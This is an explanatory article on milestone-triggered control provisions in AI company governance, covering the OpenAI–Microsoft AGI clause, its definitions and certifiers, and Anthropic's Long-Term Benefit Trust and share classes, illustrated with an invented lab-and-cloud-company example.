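# Milestone-triggered control provisions in AI company charters and partnership contracts

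## What a milestone-triggered control provision contains

A milestone-triggered control provision is a term in a company's charter or partnership contract that transfers a right over the company's technology, revenue or board when a stated event occurs. From 2019 until April 2026, agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. These terms are called the AGI clause. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) gained, in stages, the right to elect more of the company's directors. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, that right has existed alongside a single founders' share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters.

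### The five parts

Every milestone-triggered control provision has five parts, even if they don't each have their own clause. They are easiest to see in an invented example.

Larkspur, an AI lab, needs $2 billion for computers. Dunmore, a cloud company, provides the money in return for the exclusive right to sell Larkspur's models to businesses. Larkspur's founders are willing to give up that right for chatbots but not for a system that could replace an engineering firm, so the two companies agree that the exclusivity will end if such a system appears.

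"If such a system appears" won't work as contract language, so they need a **trigger**, an event that changes who holds a right once it has occurred or a named body has certified it. They agree that the trigger occurs when a Larkspur model completes, without human help, at least 80% of a sealed set of 500 paid engineering jobs.

Next they need a **certifier**, the person or body whose finding makes the trigger count under the document. Larkspur would have a strong incentive to announce a pass and Dunmore to dispute it, so they name an outside testing firm and give it 60 days to report. A trigger that both sides can easily check, such as a fixed end to the exclusivity on 1 January 2030, barely needs a certifier.

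The third part is **the right that changes**. Dunmore loses only its exclusivity. It keeps an ordinary licence to the models, and it never had a say over Larkspur's board. The same trigger could also have ended the licence or transferred a board seat.

The **holder** is the party that gains or keeps a right when the trigger occurs. Larkspur now holds the right to sell through Dunmore's competitors, and Dunmore still holds its ordinary licence. Naming "the company" as the holder is often too vague, since the founders, the investors or a nonprofit might each control what the company does with the right.

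The last part is the **amendment rule**. If the contract gives nobody else a say, Larkspur and Dunmore can agree to delete the trigger at any time, even the week before the testing firm reports. Suppose Larkspur runs short of cash in year four and Dunmore offers another billion for permanent exclusivity. The other four parts allow that trade, so to prevent it the two companies would have to give a third party a veto at the start. OpenAI and Microsoft ended their AGI clause by agreeing to new terms.

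### Boards, stock classes and trusts

A board of directors chooses and oversees the people who run a company, above all the chief executive. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for failing in their duties. As Anthropic pointed out when it announced the Trust in 2023, only stockholders have these three powers, not customers, neighbours or the general public. Changing whom a board answers to therefore requires changing who elects it.

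Milestone provisions usually work through classes of stock. A company can issue several classes of shares, each with different voting rights. If the charter lets one class elect four of seven directors, the holders of that class fill those seats however few shares they own and however little they paid for them. A charter can therefore transfer control of the board without anyone buying or selling a share, by letting a class elect one director before the trigger and a majority after it.

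Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
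| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General stockholder matters, one vote per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of directors outside the Trust's seats | None |
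| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | None |

Because one holder picks most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some exchange rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations.

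Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form lets directors put that purpose ahead of profit in a particular decision, but it gives no one outside the company a way to make them do so. Anthropic said it added the Trust because of this gap.

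The Trust is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can take them to court. A purpose trust has a stated goal instead of beneficiaries, which leaves open who can hold the trustees to that goal. Delaware law lets the trust's own documents name the enforcers, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the Trust for Anthropic. Here the enforcers are the company and groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

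### Charter or contract

A charter, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation, is a public document filed with the state. It binds the company and its stockholders. Changing it generally takes a board decision, a stockholder vote and a new filing, which is also public. When Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, outsiders could read the new version within weeks.

A partnership contract binds only the companies that signed it. They can keep it private and rewrite it whenever they agree to. Microsoft and OpenAI signed their first agreement in 2019, but its text did not become public until a lawsuit in 2026.

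(OpenAI also has a document called the Charter, first published in April 2018. Despite the name, it is a statement of mission and not a certificate of incorporation. It matters here because it defines AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

The Trust rests on both kinds of document. The certificate creates the Class T stock and fixes what it can do, while a separate Trust Agreement governs the trustees. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous loops (2026) found no way in the certificate for other stockholders to override the Trust, because converting its stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's own consent. But Morley and colleagues had written in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees, so loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the Trust's own documents.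 Judging how firm a provision is therefore requires every document that refers to it.

### Why AI companies wanted such terms

Both companies needed outside money before they knew how powerful their technology would become. OpenAI was frank about this in July 2019, when it announced its Microsoft deal and explained that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Building a product would have covered its costs, but OpenAI thought that it would also change its focus. It chose instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Limiting the deal to "pre-AGI" technologies let OpenAI sell what it had and hold back what it hoped to build, without either side having to put a price on the second.

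Anthropic's founders faced a similar dilemma. According to Morley and colleagues, they believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, that law and custom did not yet restrain the companies building it, and that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led commercially. Leading commercially meant taking money from investors, who normally expect to elect the board.

The staged design was the compromise. Anthropic argued that a young company often works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, but that checks on its leadership become more important as it matures and its effects on people outside the business (externalities) grow. It intended the Trust for extreme events, such as a choice between being first to release a model and examining it for catastrophic risks, and did not expect it to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. Anthropic also said that a gradual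 handover left time to fix an experimental structure. When it created the Trust's stock, it also gave investors in that funding round and later ones a new board seat to fill.

Anthropic called the argument about maturity a hypothesis. One weakness is that years and dollars are easy to count but are only proxies for how much a company's technology affects the world. A lab could build something dangerous while its governance was still in the simple early stage. OpenAI's clause avoided that problem by referring to the technology directly, but it required someone to say what AGI is.

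The two provisions also differed in that the AGI clause would have taken rights away from a company that had paid for them, while the Trust's provision gave rights to people who had paid nothing. This difference matters a good deal to an investor reading a draft.

### Where to read the text

The record is patchy, and it improved a lot during 2026.

Delaware supplies certificates of incorporation to anyone who asks. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes getting Anthropic's current and past versions that way, and Willison (2026), in a February note, points to a shared folder where Zach Stein-Perlman has put copies. The purpose that the directors must weigh has changed once. The 2021 certificate committed Anthropic to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and the wording about humanity's long-term benefit came later.

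Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October 2026 is now the best single source on the company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the filing's 33 exhibits, which include five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the trust and founder agreements. Less than three weeks before the filing, loops listed the Trust Agreement among the documents that Anthropic should publish. Earlier commentary that treats the Trust's internal rules as secret is therefore out of date.

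The same exhibits also contain another kind of milestone provision, which makes funding from Google and Amazon depend on Anthropic reaching certain targets. Anthropic redacted many of the numbers, including the revenue targets for Google's funding and the units of computing capacity for Amazon's, so a drafter can study how these triggers work but not where the companies set them. Securities rules allow a company to redact information that it keeps confidential and that isn't material to investors.

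For OpenAI and Microsoft, the main sources are the companies' own announcements of July 2019, October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. These are summaries by interested parties and omit the details a drafter would most want. For example, the February 2026 statement says the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but does not repeat it.

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the case that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A short Verge post, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, reports that the contract is 36 pages long and quotes its definition of AGI, which closely follows the one in OpenAI's Charter.

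Press reports of leaked documents are the weakest source, though for some terms they are the only one. In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. This is evidence about the 2023 terms, not about the 2019 contract or later ones.

After the S-1 and the trial, these texts still appear to be unpublished:

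- the 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft;
- their October 2025 agreement, with the definition of AGI then in force and the rules for the expert panel that was to verify it;
- their April 2026 agreement, with the size of the cap on what OpenAI pays Microsoft;
- the Voting Agreement that Anthropic's certificate mentions and that the Trust seems to have signed, unless the stockholders' agreement in the S-1 has replaced it;
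- the figures that Anthropic removed from its commercial contracts.

### Timeline

- **April 2018:** OpenAI publishes its Charter, with a definition of AGI.
- **22 July 2019:** OpenAI announces Microsoft's investment and its plan to license "pre-AGI" technologies.
- **2021:** Anthropic's first-round investment documents provide for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, the forerunner of the Trust.
- **2023:** Anthropic creates the Class T stock and gives it to the Trust.
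- **2023:** OpenAI and Microsoft make the agreement that reportedly defines AGI by profits.
- **December 2024:** The Information reports the $100 billion figure.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI and Microsoft announce a new agreement, with an expert panel to verify AGI.
- **27 February 2026:** The two companies state that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it are unchanged.
- **27 April 2026:** The two companies announce terms that no longer depend on AGI.
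- **Spring 2026:** The 2019 contract becomes public as a trial exhibit.
- **May 2026:** Jay Kreps resigns from Anthropic's board, which leaves one of the Trust's four seats vacant.
- **19 May 2026:** Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports the verdict.
- **1 June 2026:** Anthropic submits a draft S-1 confidentially, according to Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026).
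- **17 September 2026:** A reverse split turns the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one.
- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic files its S-1 publicly.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq and open 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026); CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the sum raised at a record $81.3 billion.

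## Defining AGI as a contractual event

OpenAI and Microsoft had tied valuable rights to AGI, so their contracts had to define it. The definition was about work in 2018, and by 2024 it also involved profit. Neither version would have been easy to apply.

The researchers who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" chose it in 2002 as a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether OpenAI's GPT-6 counts as AGI. They wanted a new term because "artificial intelligence" had come to include chess programs and spam filters. The name described an ambition, and the book didn't need a test for when a machine had achieved it.

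### The Charter's wording

OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) dates the Charter to 9 April 2018. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), divides the definition into three conditions: the systems must handle a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely on their own. They don't need consciousness, emotions or a humanlike way of thinking.

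That definition is clear enough for a statement of principles, but a contract needs more detail. It doesn't specify whether the systems have to outperform the average worker or the best specialist, or whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from early 2026, also asks how anyone could measure a system's performance at work before deploying it. The commentary misstates the test as outperforming "most humans at economically valuable work". Because "most" now describes the humans instead of the work, a program that beats most people at preparing tax returns might qualify, though it would clearly fail the original test.

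When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019, it described AGI a second way, as a system that would master a field of study to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human. This tests expertise, so a system could meet the description and still be unable to run a payroll department. OpenAI had now published two descriptions of AGI within fifteen months, and a system could meet one without meeting the other.

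The 2019 contract used the Charter's description of AGI, with one small change. The Charter refers to "systems", and the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system", as quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. Under the Charter's wording, a hundred specialised programs that together outperform people at most work could count as AGI. The contract seems to require one system that does so alone, unless it also contains the common clause under which the singular includes the plural.

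The definition of AGI mattered less in 2019 than it did later. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would hold back pre-AGI technology if licensing it went against the mission. If Brockman described the contract correctly, OpenAI could keep a dangerous system from Microsoft without having to show that it was AGI.

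### The profit condition

By November 2023 OpenAI's website described the exclusion in stronger terms. It repeated the Charter's definition of AGI, left OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had been reached, and stated that an AGI system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) and CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* both quote this passage, as does Elon Musk's 2024 complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non profit charter*.

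OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a $100 billion profit test to define AGI. According to The Information, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that "have the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the Charter's wording, not a replacement. If so, a system had to pass both tests, and the profit test could delay the arrival of AGI under the contract but not bring it forward, which favoured Microsoft.

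It is unclear how this fits with the website. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued at the 2026 trial of Musk's case that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. The Decoder also mentions a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. One possible explanation is that the contract would still have treated a system most people would call AGI as "pre-AGI" until it could earn enough, but this is a guess without the text of the 2023 agreement.

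### Where the $100 billion came from

The figure comes from limits that OpenAI once put on its investors' returns. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it let investors earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit above that was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Kahn reported that the first group of investors had a cap of 100 times their money. Later investors had different caps, and OpenAI wouldn't disclose Microsoft's.

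Evidence from the 2026 trial included some of the figures. The University of Michigan had invested $20 million and had a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion, 100 times its investment, according to Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 gave a target of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested. The Deep View, a newsletter that summarised The Information's report, gives $93 billion. Adding the smaller sums due to the first investors brings the total to about $100 billion.

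The $100 billion was a cap on what OpenAI could ever owe its earliest backers, and a system able to earn that much could pay them off. It was not an estimate of what AGI would be worth, which OpenAI told Kahn was certain to be many times the cap.

Because the threshold was taken from the investors' caps, it depended on which investors the definition covered. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, calculated that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone with a capped return. If the definition had referred to all investors instead of the earliest ones, the threshold would have almost tripled.

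The caps could also grow. Microsoft's target was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Four increases would have taken it from $92 billion to about $191 billion. It is unclear from the published reports whether the AGI test used the fixed amount owed at signing or whatever OpenAI owed at the time of the test. If it used the latter, AGI would have become harder to reach every year without any change in the technology.

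In its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI replaced the profit caps with ordinary shares, so there was no longer a maximum profit for the test to refer to. OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft the same day. The agreement still tied some rights to AGI, but neither company published the definition.

### "Able to generate" and "has generated"

Some press coverage simplified the reported test. For example, Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* described it as OpenAI generating at least $100 billion in profits, with a guess that this meant each year. But The Information's wording referred to the total that the systems are able to earn.

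Suppose Larkspur, the fictional lab that sells its models through the cloud company Dunmore, owes its early investors at most $100 billion. Larkspur has lost $30 billion so far. In January 2030 it finishes a model that can do most of the work of an engineering firm, and its accountants forecast profits of $25 billion a year.

If the contract requires a system *able to generate* $100 billion, Larkspur can argue that the trigger occurred in January 2030. If it requires Larkspur to *have generated* $100 billion, the trigger occurs in January 2034. If the contract also subtracts the earlier losses, Larkspur has to earn $130 billion, which takes until March 2035. The wording therefore determines whether Dunmore has rights to the most valuable model in the world during those four or five years.

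If Larkspur decides the model is too dangerous to sell, the model is arguably still able to generate the money, but Larkspur never earns it, so the second test never takes the model out of Dunmore's licence. A clause meant to keep dangerous technology out of commercial hands would fail because Larkspur chose not to sell the model.

The tests can also differ in the other direction. Larkspur could make $100 billion over twenty years by selling advertising and renting out computers, without ever building the engineering model. That would count as AGI under a test based on the company's earnings, but not under one based on what its AI systems can earn.

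A test based on what a model is able to earn must also specify a period, a price, and an assumption about competitors. A model that could earn $100 billion without competitors might earn almost nothing if three rivals gave away equivalent models.

### Four questions to ask of a definition

The table applies the same questions to all four tests.

| Test | Can both sides observe it? | Can one side cause or delay it? | Does it track danger or benefit? | Early or late? |
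| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Only in part, and mostly after deployment | Yes, by choosing which jobs and workers to compare | Benefit fairly well, danger less so | Could be either |
| Has world-expert mastery of more fields than any one human | In part, through examinations | Yes, by choosing the examinations | Scientific ability well, independence badly | Probably early |
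| Is able to generate about $100 billion | No, it is a forecast | Yes, through the assumptions in the forecast | Weakly | Could be either |
| Has generated about $100 billion | Yes, in audited accounts | Yes, through spending and prices | Weakly | Probably years late |

Other industries have had trouble with the first question. Reuters compares the AGI clause to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. Some early bonds had vague terms, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane lasted five years. Newer bonds tend to use triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, when one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. In both cases the parties use something anyone can check as a substitute for what they care about. The substitute can fail, since a storm can destroy a town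 but miss the place where wind speed is measured. There are many measures of AI progress, but nobody agrees on which one is close enough to AGI to use as a trigger.

On the second question, audited profits are less safe than they look. According to The Verge, OpenAI's August 2018 term sheet for investors reserved the right to put all of its cash flow back into research and warned that the company might never make a profit. A company with that freedom can postpone a profit milestone for as long as it likes. Under the AGI clause, however, OpenAI would usually have wanted to reach the milestone sooner, because reaching AGI would have ended payments to Microsoft of about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. Microsoft also had some influence over OpenAI's profits, because it sold OpenAI much of its computing power and could have lowered those profits by raising prices.

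The third question depends on why the parties wanted the clause. OpenAI wanted to keep its most powerful technology under the control of people with a duty to humanity. The Charter's wording serves that purpose better than either profit test because it refers to what the technology can do, but it still misses some cases. A system that could help design a biological weapon but couldn't do bookkeeping would not be AGI under the Charter, and Microsoft would have kept its licence to it.

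### The case for each wording

The best defence of the Charter's wording is that no more precise definition written in 2019 would have lasted. OpenAI's announcement that July listed writing text as the newest thing AI could do. If the companies had chosen a benchmark, it would probably have been something like reading comprehension or competition mathematics. AI systems have since passed the average human score on both, as Reuters notes, citing Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Microsoft could therefore have lost its rights to a chatbot just because it did well on tests. A loose standard leaves the judgement to people who have seen the technology, and OpenAI intended those people to be a board with a duty to its mission.

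Contracts often use loose words like "reasonable," which courts have interpreted for centuries, but courts have no such experience with "AGI." The 2026 trial didn't change this. The Information reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. Without precedent, a disputed declaration would have been very hard to challenge, and the board making it would have been deciding whether its own company could stop paying Microsoft.

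One advantage of the profit test is that accountants can check profits. Another is that Microsoft would not lose its rights until OpenAI had something valuable enough to pay what it owed, so OpenAI could not have ended the licence just by announcing a capable model.

However, an auditor can certify only profits already earned, and the reported test concerned profits that a system could earn. If The Decoder is right that the Charter's wording remained alongside the profit condition, the parties could still dispute the meaning of "most economically valuable work" and could now dispute profit forecasts as well. The condition gave Microsoft some protection against an early declaration of AGI, but it gave neither side certainty. If an investor mainly wants its money back, the contract can let the licence run until the investor has received an agreed amount, without referring to AGI.

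### Has AGI arrived?

By the start of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft were using very different standards for AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed, according to Reuters. Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10%, a rate Reuters calls improbable. The AGI clause was still in force when both men spoke.

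The argument intensified after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) recounts that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing but ended it with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In a separate interview, he said he personally thought "we're there". Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

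Brockman was right about the Microsoft contract, which had stopped depending on AGI in April. But AGI may still matter in OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in early 2026 that part of Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI.

Those who deny that Astra is AGI have been more specific about their reasons. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, said it did not claim that Astra was AGI, according to 吴. The test puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and measures whether it can work out the goal and reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are genuine, but the first is closer to the ability of the model alone, and the second to that of the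 model plus the software built around it. If a contract had set its trigger at 80% on this test without specifying the software, each party could have cited a score in its favor.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls Astra "proto-AGI". One of his arguments is that the public evidence doesn't show it to be superior at most economically valuable work. This is the most relevant objection for a drafter, because it uses the test in the 2019 contract, and the scores that 吴 collects support it. Astra reached 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but only 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one that resembles ordinary office processes. Huxiu adds that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

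On this evidence, Astra did not meet the Charter's definition in September 2026, though no benchmark covers close to "most" valuable work. Astra more plausibly meets OpenAI's other 2019 description, which refers to world-class expertise in many fields.

The profit tests would also have given different results. OpenAI is far from having earned $100 billion in profit, and in late 2024 it didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. It is harder to tell whether its systems are able to earn that much. Luciano-Adams gives OpenAI's value in May 2026 as $852 billion, and investors who pay that price must expect long-run profits far above $100 billion. OpenAI's lawyers could have cited the valuation as evidence, and Microsoft's could have replied that investors were also paying for future models.

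People could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they use different standards. OpenAI's Charter focuses on economic value, ARC Prize's founder François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system learns, and Google DeepMind scores a profile of mental abilities. Huxiu's argument that the disagreement is a sign AGI hasn't arrived, because a real arrival would have ended it, is therefore unconvincing.

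A more serious problem is that a licence has to end on a particular day, and the arrival of AGI may not have an identifiable date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom 吴 cites, expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to find the turning point, even afterwards. Brockman's suggestion that people may one day look back on Astra as the start of AGI has the same difficulty, because the start would be recognised only in hindsight.

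## Choosing who certifies that the event has happened

If nobody can identify the day AGI arrives, a contract can instead use the day a named certifier finds that it has. OpenAI and Microsoft did this, and they changed the certifier as the technology improved. At first, OpenAI's board decided alone. Later, Microsoft reportedly gained a say over part of the decision, and in October 2025 the companies added a panel of outside experts.

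### Six possible certifiers

Dunmore, the fictional cloud company, has an exclusive right to sell the models of Larkspur, the fictional lab, until a model completes 80% of 500 engineering jobs without human help. Suppose this right is worth $40 million a month to Dunmore, which it would lose once the milestone is certified.

If Larkspur certifies the event, the decision is quick and costs almost nothing, because Larkspur works with the model every day. But Larkspur gains from certification, so Dunmore will pay less for the deal to cover the risk that Larkspur certifies too early. If Dunmore is the certifier, it earns $40 million for every month it withholds certification, so it may never certify the event.

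Requiring both companies to agree that the event has happened gives Larkspur very little, since the two could always end the exclusivity by agreement without any trigger. This requirement helps Larkspur only if the contract forbids Dunmore to refuse unreasonably, because Larkspur can then sue if Dunmore does.

An outside firm might charge $3 million, which is small next to $40 million a month. Independence is a harder problem, because few people can judge an advanced AI system, and many of them work for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Dunmore could also gain months by objecting to each firm that Larkspur proposes.

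A judge has no stake in the result and can force both sides to produce evidence. However, a court can act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case. A case can take years and can make private documents public, as happened with the 2019 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

Some triggers, such as calendar dates, need no certifier. When OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause in April 2026, they agreed that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to *OpenAI Microsoft renegotiate contract*. Financial milestones can still need a certifier. Anthropic's fundraising milestone, for example, relied on a finding by its own board.

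| Certifier | Cost | How someone could capture or stall it | Use in an AI provision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The party that gains | Almost nothing | It can certify too early, or a backer can change who runs it | OpenAI's board, until October 2025 |
| The party that loses | Almost nothing | It can refuse forever | No known example |
| Both jointly | Negotiating time | Either can refuse | The 2023 profit condition, according to press reports |
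| An outside panel | Fees and access to secret models | Through appointments, delays and limits on access | OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 to April 2026 |
| A court | Legal fees, years of delay and publicity | Through appeals, or by settling before judgment | None by design, though Elon Musk asked for it in 2024 |
| Nobody | Almost nothing | Nobody can stall a date, but the parties can amend it | The 2030 end to OpenAI's payments |

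### OpenAI's board

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone determined whether it had achieved AGI, as *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* notes. The decision belonged to the board of its nonprofit. A finding of AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, so the contract let the party that stood to gain certify the event.

The main argument for this arrangement was that OpenAI's board was unusual. Musk (2024) points out in *Complaint*, which began his first lawsuit against OpenAI, that the board included academics and policy experts, most of whom had no financial stake in the company. A board like that might be trusted not to declare AGI just to save money.

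Events in November 2023 weakened this argument. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November. He returned four days later, and most of the existing directors left. According to Musk's complaint, Microsoft was able to apply pressure because it had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion, OpenAI depended on its computers, and it had offered jobs at the same salary to any OpenAI employees who left. Microsoft afterwards received an observer's seat on the board. Musk alleged that the new directors were "captured, conflicted, and compliant" and would put off a finding of AGI indefinitely to protect Microsoft's licence.

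Musk had founded a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, so his account of the directors' motives isn't neutral. Others expected the opposite problem. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news analysis of the October 2025 deal, argues that OpenAI had an obvious reason to announce AGI as soon as possible so it could regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had a reason to slow the process down. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, a summary of a 2025 press report, says that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it.

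Both fears are reasonable, because the incentive to declare depended on how much OpenAI needed Microsoft at the time. A company waiting for most of a $10 billion investment will hesitate to cut off the investor, but one with plenty of other backers has more to gain by declaring. The contract gave the decision to a board but, as far as is known, didn't control who sat on it. A drafter who wants to rely on a board's independence should therefore require it in the contract, for example by giving the decision only to directors who have no ties to either company and weren't chosen by the chief executive.

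### Microsoft's say over the profit condition

The 2023 agreement reportedly limited the power of OpenAI's board. Steven Levy's *Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI Fight Is Bigger Than a Contract* (Wired, June 2025) describes two findings the board had to make. The first was that a new model met the Charter's definition of AGI. Microsoft had no vote on this and could object only by suing. The second was that the model had reached "sufficient AGI", meaning it could generate the profits owed to investors, about $100 billion.

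Microsoft had to agree to the finding about profits but couldn't dispute it unreasonably. OpenAI had to provide evidence that the model would earn those profits, and if the companies disagreed, a court might have had to decide.

If Levy's account is right, the 2023 profit test made Microsoft a joint certifier with a limited veto. The veto was probably stronger than it sounds, since Microsoft could find reasonable grounds to doubt almost any forecast of $100 billion in profit. The account also fits OpenAI's public statement in November 2023 that its board would determine when the company had reached AGI, since the board still made the first finding alone. But without the contract's text, nobody outside the companies can check how much Microsoft had to prove to refuse.

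Musk's complaint of February 2024 doesn't mention Microsoft's veto, which the press had not yet reported. It describes the board as the only certifier.

### Musk's request to a judge

Musk believed Microsoft had captured the board, so he asked a court to decide instead. He filed his complaint in San Francisco's state court on 29 February 2024. He requested, among other remedies, a ruling that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful released model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling about Q*, an unreleased project he knew about from news reports.

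His evidence for GPT-4 was largely its test scores and a remark by Microsoft's own researchers. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of a graduate admissions test. The researchers had written that it could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

The word "incomplete" weakens Musk's case, and exam results are weak evidence that a system can do most economically valuable work. Musk also described AGI as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human. That definition is easier to satisfy than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires the system to outperform people. The judge would have had to choose a definition before evaluating the model.

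Musk faced two further obstacles. He wasn't a party to Microsoft's licence, and by his own account it left the decision to OpenAI's board. Courts usually respect a contract's choice of decision-maker unless the decision-maker acts in bad faith or exceeds its authority under the contract. Musk tried to get around this by alleging that Microsoft had captured the board, but he would have had to prove a good deal about the directors before a court reached the question about GPT-4.

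The state court never ruled on the request. Musk dropped the case on 11 June 2024, one day before a hearing on OpenAI's attempt to have it dismissed, and his lawyers gave no reason, according to Malay Mail's *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024).

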